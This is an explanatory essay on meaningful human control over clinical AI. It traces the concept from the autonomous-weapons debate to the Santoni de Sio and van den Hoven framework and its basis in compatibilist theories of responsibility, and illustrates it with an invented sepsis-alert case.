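# Meaningful human control over AI in healthcare: origins and the Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven framework

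## Responsibility, control and clinical AI: the basic terms

Meaningful human control is a concept in the ethics of technology. It concerns what people must know and be able to do to remain responsible for decisions they make with automated systems or hand over to them. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Writers on medical ethics now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare, where software reads scans and ranks patients by risk, and its errors can injure or kill.

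### An invented case

In an invented case, a hospital buys software that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software uses machine learning, which means it derives its rules from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its developer sells it to many hospitals, and the purchasing manager chose it based on the developer's accuracy figures, without ordering a test on the hospital's own patients. One night, a patient on a medical ward has a slight fever and a fast pulse. The nurse enters the readings in the patient's record, but the system computes a risk score below the alert threshold and gives no warning. The night doctor, who is covering several wards, takes the lack of a warning to mean that this patient can wait. By morning the patient is in septic shock, and dies.

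The story could happen with an ordinary product. Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed that version through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. For the study, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, leaving 40% with no alert beforehand. Even at that setting, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged never developed sepsis.

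A lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms, so someone has to decide where to set it. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes how a team made this choice in an emergency department. They picked a cut-off that would avoid giving staff too many alerts, and the system then caught 76% of cases, short of the 80% target. When the system gives no alert for a particular patient, the reason can be a decision that someone made months earlier, away from the bedside.

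The hospital in the story still had reasons to buy its sepsis alert. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports a study of a different alert at five hospitals, with 6,877 sepsis patients, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers did not randomize response times, so other differences between patients or wards may explain part of the gap.

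### Causing, blame, explanation and payment

Asking who is responsible for the death can mean several things. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) quotes a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies that lists different meanings of "responsibility", including causing an outcome, owing an account of it, owing compensation for it, and being a fitting target of praise or blame.

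Many people helped to cause the death. The developer built the model, the manager bought it, and the doctor put off the examination. The nurse is also part of the causal chain, even though she did her job correctly, because the score depended on her readings.

The doctor may have contributed to the outcome without being to blame for it. Blame also depends on what she knew, or should have known, about how reliably a missing alert indicates low risk, and on whether she had a real chance to act differently. If the hospital had told its staff that patients without an alert were at low risk, the case against her is weak.

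Even if nobody did anything wrong, the hospital's managers may owe the family an account of what happened, and the hospital or its insurer may owe compensation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some legal liability, such as strict liability, requires only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. According to *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026), the legal answer also depends on the jurisdiction, the contracts and the regulatory class of the software, among other things.

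### The responsibility gap

Philosophers worry about that last possibility, called a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Andreas Matthias set out the argument for such gaps in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting with ordinary machines.

Matthias holds that a person is responsible for an action and its consequences only if she has control over them. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives in light of them. With a machine, control passes from the manufacturer to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies how the device will behave. An operator who runs the device as specified can predict what it will do and accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In his example, someone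 who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects a candle to explode.

Learning systems disrupt this arrangement for both the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer no longer writes the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so the manufacturer can only feed in test cases and check the output. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error after delivery. They have to make errors in order to learn, and a better programmer could not have removed those errors. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict what the system will do in a given case. The operator cannot predict it either, because a manual cannot explain what the manufacturer does not know. Neither has enough control, and it would be unjust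 to hold either of them responsible. Society could avoid the problem by giving up such machines, but Matthias thinks this is unrealistic because simpler programs cannot do the work.

One of his examples is a system that a research group built to look for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A patient wrongly told that she has cancer is harmed, even though the programmer did the best he could.

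The argument applies only partly to the sepsis case. The invented system, like the model that Wong and colleagues tested, does not learn while in use on the ward. Each hospital in their study tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on. The point about opacity still applies. Verdicchio and Perin likewise observe that, in machine learning generally, programmers can measure whether a system classifies known cases correctly but cannot follow what happens inside it.

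Those measurements do give foresight of a kind, though. Nobody could have predicted that this patient would get no alert. The developer could very well have predicted that a certain share of patients with sepsis would get none. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it, on the ground that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and so does not answer the question of responsibility. That seems right about the individual error and too quick about the death. A purchasing manager who knows that the system misses four cases in ten can tell the doctors, and if she does not, that is an ordinary omission, fully within her control. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a product without making its dangers known, but he treats this as a separate point. In the sepsis case it may be the main one, and a good part of the apparent gap comes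 down to who knew what and whom they told. (Later writers distinguish several kinds of responsibility gap, and the kinds have different causes.)

### Who decides: support, loops and automation bias

The obvious remedy is to have a human expert check every output. Matthias dismisses it for the lung-cancer system because that system is meant for places without an expert. Hospitals do have experts, and a common response to the risks of clinical AI is to require their oversight. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), for instance, calls human-in-the-loop arrangements essential. How much such an arrangement achieves depends on how the work is divided between the person and the machine.

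A clinical decision support system, such as the sepsis system, is software that gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. A system acts by itself when its output takes effect without a clinician's decision. The lung-cancer system would do so in a rural clinic that treated its reading as the diagnosis.

A human is in the loop if they must approve or perform a step before the system's output takes effect. A human is on the loop if the system proceeds unless they, while watching it, step in. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023), a review of 42 documents, describes surgical robots ranging from instruments that the surgeon steers directly to robots that generate their own strategies. A surgeon is in the loop when she selects one of those strategies before the robot carries it out,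 and on the loop when she monitors the robot at work and can override it.

The night doctor fits neither description well. She formally makes every decision, because the system only advises. But when no alert appears, she has nothing to approve or reject, and the decision to wait is made without anyone having considered the patient.

Her mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because no alert pointed to it (an error of omission). Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for both with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients in a simulated prescribing system, and each patient's list contained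 one clearly unsafe drug. Students missed the unsafe drug 49.1% of the time with no decision support, 8.3% of the time with correct alerts, and 77.8% of the time when the software failed to flag it. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the on-screen drug reference.

This is close to the sepsis case but not an exact match. In the condition with faulty software, each scenario also contained a false alert about a safe drug, which may have drawn attention away from the unsafe one, so the figure does not isolate the effect of silence. The participants were also students in a simulation. Experience seems to help somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed to be a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct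 ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

### Approval without control

Suppose the hospital responds to the death by putting the doctor in the loop and requiring her to sign off every score, including the low ones. If each patient gets a new score every 15 minutes, a doctor covering forty patients would have to sign 1,920 times in a twelve-hour night. That is once every 22.5 seconds, so she would approve every score without having time to examine any patients.

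If staff had to sign off only on alerts, they would have less to review, but the task would still be hard. At the threshold that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have to review 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a separate test of the same model, reports roughly 24 false alerts for each true one when every prediction is counted separately, which it judges likely to be unsustainable in routine care. Signing off on alerts would not have helped the patient in the story, who never triggered one.

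The doctor may lack information as well as time. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour after arrival if no blood count is available, and at one of the four health systems this excluded 30% of the sepsis cases. A doctor who does not know about the blood count has no reason to distrust a low score. She also cannot judge the threshold by its number alone, because the score that corresponded to catching 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another.

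A clinician may also lack the skill to check the system. A junior doctor may not recognise early sepsis unaided, in which case her approval adds no independent check. Working with the system may also weaken this skill. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites an intensive care study suggesting that clinicians under higher levels of automation may become less able to notice system errors, but adds that the literature contains little on this and no systematic tests over time. Finally, a clinician may lack authority. The night doctor cannot change the threshold or replace the product, and the nurse may think that the patient looks ill but have no power to start treatment.

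Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, conclude that being in the loop is not enough for control. They take an example from the weapons debate, in which an operator's task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The operator intentionally causes the outcome but may have no means of judging it or no alternative to it. They warn that holding her answerable anyway may be unfair, and that the charge may be hard to sustain in court. The doctor with 1,920 signatures is in the same position. Her name would be on every score, and it would be harder to identify the people who could have changed something by testing the system locally or telling the wards how much it misses.

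Those people are relevant because what happened that night depended not only on the software but also on the speed of the laboratory, the number of wards per doctor and the training that came with the purchase. This larger system is called a socio-technical system, which consists of a technical system, the people who build and use it, and the rules and institutions under which they work.

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over a system that lets humans be morally responsible for what it does. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, it requires at least tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing means that one can trace the behaviour to at least one human who understands both what the system can do and that others may hold them to account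 for what it does.

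## How the phrase arose in the debate on autonomous weapons

Campaigners introduced the phrase five years before that definition. It first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. Article 36 had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

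### A gap in British policy

The press release for the paper, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, came out on 23 April 2013, when Article 36 hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A month earlier, a defence minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control", but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

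Article 36 replied that a promise of human control settles little. Someone always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that alone is not enough. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and named three requirements, without claiming that the list was complete:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason the system proposes a given object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
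- Action: a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". The laws of war require "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose the means and call the attack off if circumstances change. Article 36 (2016) infers that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. But one attack can include several strikes on several objects, so how much this restricts machines depends on where an attack ends. If an "attack" could stretch to a whole campaign, a commander could approve the campaign as lawful on balance even though it included individually unlawful strikes.

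Some weapons already in use show how a person can control a strike without choosing its target. A commander fires a sensor-fused weapon over an area, where its sensors search for something like the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. The commander cannot influence the weapon after launch, but she has decided where it searches, and if it searches only briefly she can judge what is likely to be there. But Article 36 (2014), a briefing for delegates to United Nations talks in Geneva, points out that a tractor or a school bus might give off the same heat. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), a record of the group's statements at a later round, says that control weakens when the search is longer, the area is wider, the description of the target is broader, or the surroundings contain more objects that fit the description.

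Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word the principle differently, saying that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control of", and therefore morally responsible for, relevant decisions about military operations. They credit this to *Killing by Machine*, a leaflet that Article 36 brought to the Geneva talks in April 2015. The sentence is not in the 2013 paper, the 2014 briefing or the 2015 statements, and they present it as a synthesis of ethical concerns, so it is best read as their paraphrase. It differs from the campaigners' demand in two ways. It refers to "relevant decisions" instead of "individual attacks", which makes the principle easier to apply to fields other than warfare. It also treats moral responsibility as a result of control, whereas in 2013 accountability was one of the things that control required.

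### Three objections

In their review of the debate, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe three objections to autonomous weapons that meaningful human control had to address.

One objection is that robots of the near future cannot apply the laws of war. A soldier must tell combatants from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and use violence only where military necessity requires it. This objection is a prediction about technology, so better technology could refute it. Article 36 makes a stronger claim. The Ministry of Defence had written that proportionality would be difficult for a machine to solve, and Article 36 replied that there is nothing to solve, because no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. Applying the rule requires a person's moral judgement, and the rule has force because people who could break it choose to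 follow it.

Another objection, which the Holy See has raised at the UN, is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies, however well the machine performs. The remaining objection is the responsibility gap. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the American Patriot air defence system shot down two coalition aircraft and killed their pilots. The worry in such a case is that no human chose the targets.

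Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) assign human control a separate role in answering each objection to autonomous weapons. It must act as a fail-safe against breaches of the law, make accountability possible, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

Horowitz and Scharre found that people who used the phrase disagreed about its role. Some regard meaningful human control as a way of making sure that weapons comply with existing law. Others regard it as a further requirement, which could make a weapon illegal even if it complied with every existing rule. The two groups would disagree about a weapon that followed the laws of war more reliably than any soldier. The first would have little reason left to insist on human control, while the second would still insist on it as a matter of principle. Both could support the same phrase as long as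 no such weapon existed.

### Early attempts to say what the control consists of

Horowitz and Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They wanted a definition of meaningful human control that fitted weapons armed forces already use without controversy, and they tested other proposals against that standard. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that hardly anyone has ever controlled a weapon by that definition, because people have fired at places they could not see since the invention of the catapult, and a catapult's stone cannot be stopped after launch.

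Their test case is a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything she knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and a computer steers the missile. She has perhaps seconds to decide. They still consider her in control, unlike the button-pressing operator in an example they take from the philosopher Peter Asaro. Both rely on a machine's signal, but the pilot combines it with what she knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation to judge whether this shot is lawful.

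From such cases they derive three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

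No one person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot may bomb a target that others selected, in which case they are responsible for choosing it and she is responsible for releasing the bomb.

The approach is realistic, but it assumes that control over today's weapons is good enough. If it isn't, a definition based on current practice will also be inadequate. In 2014, Article 36 had asked for evidence on whether existing control was adequate, noting that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the target profiles of sensor-fused weapons.

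Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, leave open how far current practice should set the standard. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes ran Article 36. They start from two premises they expect most people to share: that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that unthinkingly pressing a button when a computer prompts it is not real control. For the range between these extremes, they propose four elements, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree.

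The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Reliability includes failing safely, since every tool eventually breaks, and transparency means that a practical user, rather than an ideal one in a laboratory, can find out what the system is doing and why. The user should also have accurate information about the outcome she wants, the technology, and the place where it will operate, because what even a predictable machine does depends on its surroundings.

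Next, a person must take "timely" action, while the information is still relevant, which can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Someone or something must also be able to intervene, and for very fast systems Roff and Moyes allow this to be another system or process. The last element is accountability "to a certain standard", which applies to the organisations that produce the system as well as to the commander. It is also meant to make people more careful beforehand, because they expect to face consequences.

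They then spread these elements over time, from design, purchase and training, through attacks, to the procedures for holding people to account afterwards. Their account is broader than that of Horowitz and Scharre, who concentrate on the operator's decision and the preparation for it, but it is also less definite. Moyes concedes in Article 36's background paper for the same UN meeting that listing the elements does not settle how much of each is enough. Neither paper specifies, for example, how much a commander must know about an area before she may send in a weapon that will search it for six hours, or gives a procedure for deciding.

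### A decision for each attack, or a sound procedure

Writers also disagreed about when the human decision has to happen. Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell held that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Mark Roorda argued that no human needs to be involved at the moment of attack if the commanders who deploy the weapon have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's.

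Roorda argues that there is no responsibility gap, because a human is responsible whether or not the commander follows the procedure. If she follows it, she will use the weapon only in circumstances where it behaves as she intends. If she uses it outside those circumstances, she has made a culpable decision, and one can trace the result to her.

The British Brimstone missile, an example from Article 36's 2014 briefing, illustrates both positions. Brimstone compares radar returns with a stored target signature and attacks when it finds a match. Its users can program it to start searching only after it reaches a certain point, or to accept only targets within a set area. This is control by planning, as Roorda proposes. In Afghanistan, however, the conflict was too complex for the missile to select targets alone, so the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each strike until impact,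 and the armed forces added further means of oversight. This is much closer to what Asaro asks for. The example suggests that how close the human decision must be to the attack depends on how well planners can foresee what the weapon will encounter.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the critics about the autonomous weapons of their day. These weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield, so if they started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment, they would not be under meaningful human control. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with Roorda in rejecting Asaro's general rule. They argue that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time, and that established rules and duties help determine who is in control.

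They disagree with his assumption that existing procedures will be adequate for any future weapon. A procedure that requires a commander to understand the weapon does not ensure that she does. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who lists what a general would have to assess before deployment, including the weapon's range and accuracy compared with human-operated weapons, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. On their account, a general is not in control if she approves deployment without being able to judge these things, or if she does not regard the weapon's actions as her own responsibility. There is some evidence that reliance on computers weakens that sense of responsibility.

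This answers Roorda well, whose argument assumes a commander who understands her weapon. It answers Asaro less fully. Horowitz and Scharre report that he derives the need for human judgement from rights to human dignity. If the victim is owed a human decision, showing that someone earlier in the process remains responsible for the death does not help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define control by what responsibility requires, which leaves the objection of principle largely unanswered.

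Roff later took a position close to Roorda's. In her Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay *Magnifying human confusion*, written about ten years into the debate, she insists that the relevant control consists of rules and processes and was never physical control over a weapon. She thinks that demanding a human finger on every trigger has perverse results, such as favoring an unguided mortar over a more accurate system that would do less harm. The 2013 paper does ask for a positive human act to start each attack, but it does not require a finger on every trigger, since one attack can cover several targets.

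### Why vagueness helped diplomats and hindered designers

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. An open phrase was useful because a precise threshold would have divided the delegates. In April 2015, Article 36 told them that no state had argued for weapons without human control, or with human control "that is devoid of meaning". According to Roff's essay, Moyes said privately that meaningful human control was a "political concept" designed to bring states to the negotiating table.

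People soon used the phrase to mean control over different things, so a weapon could meet one version of the requirement and fail another. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were leaving out the words "over individual attacks". Some meant control over weapon systems, others over certain critical functions of a weapon. Human Rights Watch, in its treaty proposals, asks for meaningful human control over "the use of force", arguing that a duty about conduct will not go out of date when the technology changes.

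Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". It could make an unsolved problem look solved, and could lead to bad policy if it entered international agreements undefined. Article 36 replied that such critics fixate on one adjective, and that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are equally vague until someone says what the control consists of. Moyes preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggests human meaning rather than something technical or bureaucratic. He also suspected that some governments disliked the formula because they had not proposed it.

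The reply is enough for anyone who only wants a different adjective, but Horowitz and Scharre wanted the principle spelled out. Article 36 agreed that the details were missing and wanted states to accept the principle first and settle them afterwards. Its critics thought that a principle without details might commit states to nothing, or to the wrong thing.

Diplomats can work in Article 36's order, but engineers have to build something before the negotiations end. Roff and Moyes admit that there was no agreement on the form of control that designers should be working to embed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this problem, arguing that without a detailed theory, policy-makers and designers do not know which regulations and design guidelines follow from the principle.

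### The UN talks up to November 2026

The talks went on for more than a decade. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, its group of governmental experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether the instrument should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged states to use these elements to negotiate a binding protocol over one year.

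The conference ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of the 21st and ended without agreement on such a negotiation. States gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028, the Turkish outlet Anews reported. The group is to keep developing an instrument and recommend its legal form in 2028. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. A single objection cannot stop a resolution in that committee.

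Campaigners favour the word "meaningful", but others in these debates use different adjectives. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that humans cannot "meaningfully" control, while the UN, according to Khaama Press, has warned about systems without adequate human judgement and control. American policy has called since 2012 for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2016 paper for delegates, Roff argued that the American formula and meaningful human control are equivalent, since both place the legal duties on people and neither requires physical control of the weapon. Article 36 itself invited states in 2014 to reaffirm "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate)" control.

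Changing the adjective may therefore matter little, but replacing "control" with "judgement" could matter more, because a commander can judge carefully before launch and then be unable to stop the weapon when circumstances change. Roff and Moyes include the capacity for timely intervention among the four elements they propose.

According to Anews, the experts' new mandate is to address how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. This is closer to the first of the two positions that Horowitz and Scharre describe, in which human control serves to keep weapons within the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Anews, wants to go further and ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

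## Guidance control: the theory of responsibility behind the framework

The weapons debate produced lists of what control might involve but no theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for one in work on free will, where philosophers have long asked what kind of control a person must have over her actions to be morally responsible for them. The same question arises about what a person does through a machine. Writers on computer and robot ethics had already discussed whether people remain responsible for what military robots, self-driving cars and healthcare robots do. But according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, they had not used the accounts of control in theories of responsibility.

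### Why a compatibilist theory

The free will debate starts from causal determinism, the thesis that everything that happens follows inevitably from the laws of nature and the state of the world in the distant past. Incompatibilists hold that free will and responsibility could not exist in such a world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments for this. One is that a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise, but determinism allows only one future. The other is that she must be the ultimate source of her action, but if determinism is true, sufficient causes of that action existed before she was born. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true.

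Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, believe that humans have a special power to make decisions that ordinary causes don't determine. Others, called sceptics, believe that nobody has this power and that nobody is ever responsible. Scepticism is no use to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because if it is true, no design can keep humans responsible. Libertarianism is awkward for them because it suggests that nobody is responsible for a decision once it is made by something without the special power. Compatibilists explain responsibility by ordinary capacities, so they need not accept that handing a decision to a machine always ends responsibility for it.

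This is a reason to prefer compatibilism for this purpose, though it doesn't rule out a libertarian account. A libertarian could say that the manager who freely chose to buy the sepsis software is responsible for what followed. But compatibilists describe control in terms of how a decision process works, and engineers can examine and change that process.

Present-day compatibilists hold that acting freely requires a capacity for rational control. Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume required only that a person do what she wants and that nothing stop her, but someone who is hallucinating may also meet that condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the version of compatibilism that the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). According to the encyclopedia, many regard this version as the gold standard of contemporary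 compatibilism.

### Jones, Black and the actual mechanism

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes regulative control, which a person has if she has genuine access to alternatives, from guidance control, which she has if her action comes from a reason-responsive mechanism that is her own. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control.

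Their reason comes from a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black wants Smith shot, and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into doing it if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers. He shoots Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems fully responsible for it.

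If he is, one has to look at what actually produced the shooting, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism. Here it is Jones's ordinary practical reasoning. To test it, one keeps the mechanism the same, leaves Black out, and asks what it would have produced if the reasons had been different, for example if Jones had learned that Smith's child was in the room. If he would then have put the gun down, the mechanism responds to reasons. This does not mean that Jones could have put the gun down with Black standing by. Responsiveness to reasons is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that will not break because it is packed in foam. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, add that if Black had stepped in, a different mechanism would have been at work, so that case is not evidence about the mechanism Jones used.

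Philosophers still dispute whether such cases succeed. If they do, someone may have been in control of a machine even if nobody could have stopped it at the last moment.

### Responding to reasons

Reason-responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity than reactivity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a supplement to an earlier edition of the same article, illustrates this with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz. She needs money and would stop for $1,000, but not for $100. If she would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001, her behaviour would depend on reasons, but not in a sane enough pattern for guidance control. The agent must recognise a range of reasons that fit together, including some moral ones.

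Suppose Matilda now hears that her mother is seriously injured and needs her. She thinks she ought to go but keeps dancing. She is receptive to this reason but does not react to it. If responsibility required people to act on every sufficient reason, neither Matilda nor anyone else who knowingly does wrong could be blamed. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require only weak reactivity, which means that there is at least one sufficient reason on which the mechanism would have led the agent to act. They call the combination of regular receptivity and weak reactivity moderate reason-responsiveness.

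Critics, including Michael McKenna and Paul Russell, find the result odd. People would blame Matilda for ignoring her mother, but the proof that she had the necessary control is that money would have stopped her. Fischer and Ravizza answer that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

Phobias are a test case for how well a person's mechanism must respond to reasons for that person to be responsible. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, an agoraphobic does not go out into the street to help someone he could rescue without serious risk. He agrees that he should help, but his phobia makes it "extremely difficult". They count him, along with people under the influence of potent drugs, among those whose mechanism does not respond well enough.

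Fischer and Ravizza would not necessarily excuse him. The philosopher Alfred Mele asked them about Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but who would run out if the house were on fire. Because he would respond to at least one reason to leave, they accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home. He need not be blameworthy, they add, because responsibility only makes a person a candidate for praise or blame. He would not be responsible if his urge to stay inside were irresistible. Fischer later said he would be open to a stricter reactivity condition under which people like Fred are not responsible, although it might be hard to say exactly how strong an urge must be to excuse someone. The example in the 2018 paper fits this stricter version better than the original theory.

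### Making the mechanism one's own

A mechanism can respond to reasons without being the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists implant a very strong desire to be violent, without her knowledge. She meets a friend for coffee and attacks the friend. She would have held back if that had been the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, so the mechanism that led to the attack is moderately reason-responsive. They think she is still not responsible, because the mechanism is not her own.

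On their account, a person makes a mechanism her own by "taking responsibility" for it, which involves three steps:

- She sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in that her choices and actions have effects in the world.
- She accepts that she is a fair target for other people's reactive attitudes, such as resentment and respect, because of how she acts.
- She bases both beliefs on the evidence in an appropriate way.

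People typically acquire these beliefs gradually through their moral education. They do not have to repeat the steps for every action, because they take responsibility for a kind of mechanism, such as ordinary practical reasoning. Judith has not done this for the implanted mechanism. If she found out about the operation and accepted the result, she could become responsible for what she did from then on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same condition to brainwashing, indoctrination and subliminal persuasion.

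Frankfurt rejects this verdict on manipulation. He holds that someone given a new character by a manipulator is responsible for the choices that follow from it, since circumstances beyond our control shape everyone's character. Other critics ask whether a sufficiently skilled manipulator could implant the three beliefs as well. The requirement that the beliefs rest on the evidence "in an appropriate way" is meant to exclude this, but it is hard to say what counts as appropriate without assuming the answer.

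Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use ownership to explain why someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. She knows the method is random, has chosen to rely on it, and has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the result.

The example is closer to the problem of machines than the others, because part of the decision takes place outside the person's head. It also does not fit the theory neatly. A coin does not respond to reasons, so if it is part of the mechanism, the mechanism fails the responsiveness condition and she lacks guidance control over the choice. She is still responsible, because her earlier decision to use a coin came from her own reasoning. A person can therefore be responsible for a device's output without controlling it in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

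### From one mind to people and machines

Fischer and Ravizza mainly had in mind mechanisms inside a single human mind or brain. The 2018 paper extends their conditions to machines by an argument that one can set out as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own.
2. According to an influential view in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, human decisions and actions do not depend on brain mechanisms alone. The mind is "extended, embedded, and embodied", as philosophers including Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued.
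3. The mechanism through which a person acts can therefore include artefacts and engineering systems.
4. An autonomous system is part of the mechanism through which the people who design and use it act in the world.
5. The conditions of responsiveness and ownership therefore apply to people and machine together.

Someone with a failing memory who looks up every address in a notebook illustrates the idea of an extended mind. She uses the notebook much as other people use their memory, so it is arbitrary to count only what is inside her skull as part of how she finds her way. Similarly, the mechanism that left the sepsis patient waiting would include the software, the alert threshold, the nurse's readings and the doctor who saw no alert.

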